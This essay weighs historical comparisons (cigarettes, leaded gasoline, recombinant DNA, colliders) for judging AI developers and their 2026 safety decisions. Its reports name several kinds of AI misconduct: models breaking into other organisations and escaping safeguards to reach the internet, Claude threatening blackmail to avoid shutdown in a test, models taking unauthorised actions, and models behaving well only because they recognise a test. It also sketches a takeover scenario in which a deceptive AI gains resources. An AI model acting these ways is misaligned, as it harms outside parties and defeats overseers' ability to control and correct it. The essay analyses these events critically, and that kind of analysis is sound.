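Very small probability estimates deserve the most suspicion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped review the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a figure that small, even if the collider is perfectly safe.

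### Which fears this affects

The observation selection effect matters for fears of extinction and for disasters that would probably cause it. It doesn't affect the record of harms that leave plenty of survivors, however large. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed tens of millions of people, and the survivors recorded it in detail. Writers' choices about what to cite may skew the records of cigarettes, leaded gasoline and thalidomide, but that is a different kind of selection bias.

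A researcher should therefore record the worst outcome people feared in each case, and count fears of extinction separately from the rest. Some cases belong in both groups. For example, a microbe from the Moon might have killed everybody or caused an epidemic that most people survived. The survivors would have recorded such an epidemic, so the lack of such a record is ordinary evidence against the milder fear.

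## Applying the corrected record to AI developers

A researcher who has found the missing cases, corrected the count and set fears of extinction apart must still decide which cases bear on AI developers. People are easily swayed by irrelevant resemblances. Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) reports three experiments that showed this. In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

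In the third, 42 political science students advised on an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. Some read a version that recalled the 1930s, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read one that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during that war. None of these details affected what the United States should do, but students who read the 1930s version recommended a more forceful response.

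Lessons from history also slightly change what people expect to happen next. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) gave some participants a text that blamed the Second World War on the harsh Versailles Treaty, and others a text that blamed it on the lenient Munich Agreement. Everyone then read an invented newspaper article about American negotiations with Iran, which described the American position as either tough or conciliatory. In the first two studies, with 132 and 392 participants, people expected a worse outcome when the American position matched the mistake they had just read about. Across all four studies the effect was tiny, about 0.08 of a standard deviation, but it was about three times as large among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. Much of the audience for comparisons between AI and cigarettes also knows relatively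 little about AI.

People may draw a different lesson from the one in the story. In an experiment by Beer, Healy and colleagues, participants read about either the slaughter of the First World War or the Allies' weakness before the Second, then chose policies in a dispute between two fictional countries. Politicians usually draw opposite lessons from those histories, but both texts led participants with dominant personalities to choose more hostile actions.

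A past case is relevant to AI developers only if it shares features with them that affect the answer to the question being asked. Cigarette makers and AI companies both earn money from a product whose dangers they are likely to learn of first. This similarity is relevant to whether AI companies will hide what they know, but not to whether AI is dangerous, just as a chocolate maker's profits have no bearing on whether chocolate is poisonous.

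### What the developers believed and did

The five questions asked earlier about cigarettes, leaded gasoline, recombinant DNA and colliders can be asked about AI developers too. One is who believed in the danger, and how strongly. Not everyone in the industry does, as LeCun's remarks show. Amodei does, and he sets out the risks at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), but he rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he wrote in November that he thought it possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he believes in a serious danger that careful developers can control, and critics who say he expects disaster and builds anyway misdescribe that belief.

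Amodei's belief in AI's risks also came early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dates his work on them to 2016, years before Anthropic had anything to sell. That makes him more like the biologists of the 1970s than the cigarette makers, who learned that their product was dangerous after decades of sales.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the company had held back its first Claude model for about six months, at a commercial cost. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used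 to market itself.

Several developers then found that their own systems had broken into other organisations during tests. KTVU lists the disclosures. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case in August and Google in September.

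Some developers responded by pausing work. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In September an internal OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models and later said that it had lost ground to competitors as a result. OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns.

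That month Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

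UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that over 100 more employees were moving to safety-related work and that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. But smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (in Spanish) reports that Amodei described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also proposed that the law require an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times as long as the one Anthropic had adopted.

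#### What the delays show about sincerity

An observer can weigh a delay the same way as a decision to keep building, by asking how much more often sincere developers would do it than insincere ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere developer would have had a 60% chance of delaying training and an insincere one a 20% chance. An observer who began at even odds should then put the chance of sincerity at 75% after a delay. If an insincere developer would have delayed half the time, for publicity, the figure is only about 55%.

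There are reasons to choose either assumption. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record 11 days before the announcement, and a reputation for caution may have been worth a good deal at the time. But six weeks is a lot of time to lose in this industry. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted it. If so, this pause is better evidence than the ones in August, because almost any company might stop work after its product had broken into somebody else's computers.

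The date a history ends matters here, as it did for Hirschman's account of inflation in Chile. A history ending in February 2026 would show Anthropic abandoning a promise to pause, while one ending in November would show it delaying a model because its own safeguards fell short, which is roughly what the old promise required. Events are still continuing, so the case remains undecided, though the delays now place Anthropic with the makers who continued with limits.

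### Comparing the features that matter

| Feature | Cigarettes | Leaded gasoline | Recombinant DNA | Heavy-ion colliders | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' belief | Strong among company scientists | Strong about the factory liquid only | A small chance of serious harm | Danger negligible | Divided; some leaders call the danger serious but controllable |
| Disclosure | Public denial | Open dispute in 1925, then reassurance | Open letter | Published reviews | Public warnings and incident reports, not always prompt |
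| Profit motive | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak, though jobs and budgets were at stake | Strong |
| Outside checks | Very few for decades | One committee, then research paid for by industry | Funder's rules and city ordinances | Reviews by interested physicists | Some outside testing, much of it voluntary |
| Testing in small steps | Possible, but the disease takes decades | Possible, but nobody did it properly | Yes, on mice | Partly, at lower energies | Yes for many faults, not for the worst outcome |
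| Worst outcome feared | Mass deaths from cancer | Slow poisoning of the public | An epidemic | Destruction of the Earth | Human extinction |

None of the four historical cases in the table matches AI developers in every row. AI developers resemble the cigarette and gasoline companies in profit motive, the biologists in disclosure, and the physicists in the severity of the harm that some people fear. A writer can therefore make any of the four look like the obvious precedent by mentioning only the rows that match.

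AI developers differ most from cigarette makers in disclosure, but not consistently. Anthropic published the results of a test in which Claude, working for an invented company, threatened to reveal an employee's affair after discovering that he was about to shut it down. Google, by contrast, told the public about Gemini's break-ins four months after they happened, following an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Outsiders also can't compare what companies publish with what the companies know. The cigarette companies' public promises looked good in 1954, and their private papers came out only decades later.

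Profit gives a developer a reason to play down a danger. Rogelberg reports that Amodei acknowledged "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Critics such as LeCun suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate the danger to attract attention or win favourable laws, which nobody has accused cigarette makers of doing. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, notes that both Amodei and Altman softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares. That fits a wish to reassure investors better than a wish to frighten people, and it is a reason to read any company's public statements alongside its costly decisions.

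CBS News noted in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring safety tests of commercial AI. Governments do test some models. According to Nolan, one of the incidents behind Anthropic's summer pause came to light when a model called Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. But City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that the institute did not get access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release. In June 2026, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

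Developers can test many faults on a small scale. After the blackmail test, Anthropic changed Claude, ran the test again, and reported that the blackmail had stopped. This is similar to feeding altered bacteria to mice, but those bacteria were close to the ones people feared. The AI that people fear most would be more capable than any model yet tested, and it might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested.

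The record has to list the severity of each fear separately. Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that AI's risks had become undeniable and gave cybersecurity as his main example. The break-ins that summer support him on cybersecurity, but they don't show whether people will lose control of AI for good. Leaded gasoline is a useful precedent because its makers were right about the danger to factory workers but had no good evidence either way about the danger to the public. Khlaaf makes a related criticism of Anthropic, that it has focused on possible catastrophes at the expense of present harms such as chatbot errors.

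### Testing Amodei's cigarette comparison

Amodei warned that AI companies could end up like cigarette companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet. In its weakest form, the warning is that silence can keep a harmful product on sale for a long time. One well-documented case is enough to support that, and cigarettes provide it. According to an interview published by the Levin Center (2022), American regulators announced in 1994 that they had evidence of companies deliberately raising nicotine levels, and an industry spokesman replied that he had no idea what they meant. That was four decades after the Plaza Hotel meeting. Cigarettes were then killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, and the government barely regulated them.

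A stronger claim is that openness would have prevented much of the harm. A list of concealed harms can't establish this, because it contains no open companies. Leaded gasoline is a partial test, and it counts somewhat against the claim. Newspapers reported the Bayway deaths, and Henderson and Hamilton objected in public, yet sales resumed within about a year. Openness helps when somebody who hears the warning can act on it. Smokers who learned the truth could quit, but nobody can personally opt out of a catastrophe caused by AI. The comparison is therefore a better argument for compulsory disclosure to a body with the power to intervene than for publishing warnings. Amodei has come to a similar position, writing in November that only a law could secure widespread compliance.

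The comparison gives no support to the claim that AI is probably dangerous because cigarettes were. If cigarettes had proved harmless, nobody would make the comparison. Amodei did not make that claim, but listeners can easily think he did.

Critics who turn the cigarette comparison against Amodei argue that the companies' worse fault was to keep selling. Avoiding the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found means setting aside the later deaths and asking what the executives knew, who bore the harm and what alternatives the executives had. The comparison is fair on the first two points, because cigarette and AI companies both had evidence of danger and exposed people who had not agreed to it. The alternatives differ more. A cigarette executive could have said, like Amodei, that others would supply the product anyway, but could hardly have claimed that the world needed cigarettes.

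### Testing the lists of needless fears

Together, Andreessen's and LeCun's examples seem to form a simple argument that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

Critics reply that the lists contain only technologies that turned out to be safe. Airships never appear, because the people who warned that they were too dangerous for mass transport were right. The examples show that people overestimated the dangers of technologies that proved safe. Applying this to AI requires already knowing that AI will prove safe, which is the point in dispute. An opponent could list airships, asbestos and thalidomide and conclude with equal justification that AI is deadly.

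A better list of cases than LeCun's weakens the premise that fears of new technology are usually unfounded. More than half of the health warnings Mazur studied proved valid, and warnings from scientists had the best record. Many of the people who fear AI are scientists who work on it, unlike the critics in LeCun's examples of writing, printing and railways.

One of LeCun's replies in the Munk Debate is more relevant. Bengio had argued that AI is unlike earlier inventions because it could design improved copies of itself, and LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers 50 years before. The feared danger is the same in both cases, but the computers of the 1970s could not do AI research, so their harmless record does not show whether the fear is justified. By November 2026 the possibility of AI improving itself was close enough for Anthropic to impose its 14-day wait. The correct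 label for this case is "undecided."

Andreessen uses fire to argue that benefits can outweigh harms, and a list of false alarms is irrelevant to that argument. The example of fire supports his claim only for harms that leave enough people alive to enjoy the benefits.

#### The reply about repeated correction

A better defense of the lists is that many of the technologies on them were dangerous at first, and people made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Early engines often caught fire, so designers added firewalls and extinguishers. In 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted above a New York street in front of a crowd, and the city had dangerous overhead wires taken down. On this view, the people who feared electricity were partly right, and their fears helped remove the danger. AI developers might make their systems safe in the same way.

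The claim that people correct a technology's failures over time describes a process, so it is easier to test than a list of examples. Correction works if each failure is small enough to survive, if people notice it soon, and if somebody has a reason to fix it. Engine fires meet all three conditions. Cigarettes did not meet the second condition for decades, because lung cancer takes so long to develop, and then did not meet the third. Leaded gasoline also failed to meet the second and third. Examples of successful correction are themselves chosen by outcome, because they leave out technologies such as passenger airships, which were largely abandoned instead of corrected.

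The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Developers noticed the break-ins, disclosed them, paused and changed their procedures, much as engineers do after a fire. But an OpenAI model escaped its restrictions again in September, after the pause in August, so the first corrections were not enough.

Whether correction could fail completely depends on facts about AI that are not in any list of historical cases. For a disaster to happen before it could be corrected, developers would have to build a system far more capable than people that runs fast enough on existing hardware. The system would also have to gain enough resources to do great harm, and people and other AI systems would have to be unable to stop it, perhaps because it had deceived them. Doubters can challenge each step, for example by arguing that extra computing power brings diminishing gains. Finding one of these steps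 very unlikely is a much better reason for calm than a historical case such as the Ottoman ban on printing.

### The best case for each side

The strongest argument against the developers does not depend on past disasters. If a company's leaders think their product might kill a large share of humanity, they are imposing that risk on people who have not consented, and they profit from it. The history of railways does not resolve this objection. Kent's question to the physicists applies more strongly here, because he was discussing an upper bound that nobody believed to be the true risk, whereas Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is an actual estimate. Coxon makes a similar argument, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he urged other employees to rethink their work.

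The strongest argument for the developers is that the danger does not depend on them alone. If several companies and governments can build powerful AI, the risk may stay as high or even rise when one careful company stops building it. A careful company that continues can discover safer methods and press others to adopt them, which Amodei calls a race to the top.

Both sides can accept the other's main premise. They disagree about whether a careful competitor improves its rivals' conduct more than it speeds up the race. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic does both, and that the improvement doesn't justify the acceleration if even the best current practice is badly inadequate. He accepts that the company sometimes gives up revenue to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

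History could help with this narrower question if researchers looked for industries in which companies competed on safety. From the 1950s, cigarette manufacturers competed to sell filtered and low-tar brands, but smokers of those brands ran much the same risks. Carmakers compete for good crash-test results, and newer cars protect their occupants far better than older ones. Two cases picked from memory don't show how often such competition makes products safer, but a complete list is feasible because companies that compete on safety leave advertisements and test records whether or not their products become safer.

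#### Whether AI has a comparison class at all

Some people reject using historical cases to judge AI developers, arguing that nothing in history is sufficiently like AI. *Thinking Through Historical Analogies*, a 2025 study of how people made sense of the pandemic, distinguishes comparisons within a domain, such as Covid-19 with the 1918 influenza, from comparisons between domains, such as ventilators with wartime bombs. Every comparison between AI and an older technology is of the second, looser kind. No earlier product could carry out research, write its own successor's code or break into a company without being instructed to.

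The choice of reference class also changes the answer. AI could be classed as a new technology, a profitable product whose makers fear it, or a feared cause of extinction. Each class has a different record, and the last contains only cases that humanity survived.

Amodei objects to base rates for another reason. He denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He is right that a single average can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 makers were careful and 60 careless, and that harm followed in 10% of the careful cases and 50% of the careless ones. The overall rate of 34% describes neither group, so a careful maker should use the 10% rate.

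But this reasoning does not change the base rate within each group, and makers are poor judges of which group they belong to. The gasoline companies believed that their handling rules had dealt with the danger. The researcher should therefore sort makers by precautions that outsiders could check, and AI developers should expect to be sorted the same way.

The lack of a close historical match for AI matters less for questions about companies than for questions about the technology. Questions about companies include how often firms keep voluntary safety promises when competitors gain on them, and how often they report accidents before a journalist asks. AI developers are ordinary firms in these respects, so there are thousands of cases to examine. Most are unremarkable, and none were chosen to make an argument about AI.

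### A checklist for judging a historical comparison

1. Ask what the comparison is meant to prove. Cigarettes support a claim about what silence can do, but not a claim about how often feared dangers prove real.
2. Check that the shared features affect that claim. Gilovich's students changed their advice because of boxcars and the name of a hall.
3. Ask whether a case with the opposite ending could have been on the list. Airships could not have been on LeCun's, and a false alarm could not have been on a list of concealed harms.
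4. Find out who believed in the danger, when, and which danger. The makers of leaded gasoline knew that the liquid could kill their workers, which is not evidence that they privately feared for the public.
5. Check the label on each ending. LeCun's example of computers that design their successors is undecided, and some readers count recombinant DNA as an averted harm.
6. Ask whether anyone would have survived to record the other ending. If not, a string of happy endings says little about the risk unless it is very long.
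7. Look at where the story stops. Anthropic looks different in February 2026 and in November 2026.
8. Work out how skewed the citations would have to be to reverse the conclusion. For Mazur's warnings, a ratio of 1.4 is enough to bring the valid share below half.
9. Judge each decision by what the makers knew and could have done at the time. A harmless ending does not excuse a reckless gamble, and a pause does not prove sincerity if an insincere company would have paused as well.
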